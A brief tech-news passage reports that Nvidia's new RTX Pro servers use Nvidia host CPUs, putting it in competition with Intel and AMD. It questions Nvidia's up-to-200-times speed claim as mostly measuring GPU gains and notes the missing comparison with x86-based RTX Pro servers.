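Earlier RTX Pro servers mostly used Intel or AMD processors, so the new ones put Nvidia in direct competition with the two companies for the host CPU. Nvidia says the new servers can run some programs up to 200 times as fast as servers with only x86 CPUs, but that comparison mainly measures what the GPUs contribute. Nvidia did not say how the new servers compare with RTX Pro servers that have Intel or AMD processors, which a business would need to know before giving up x86.
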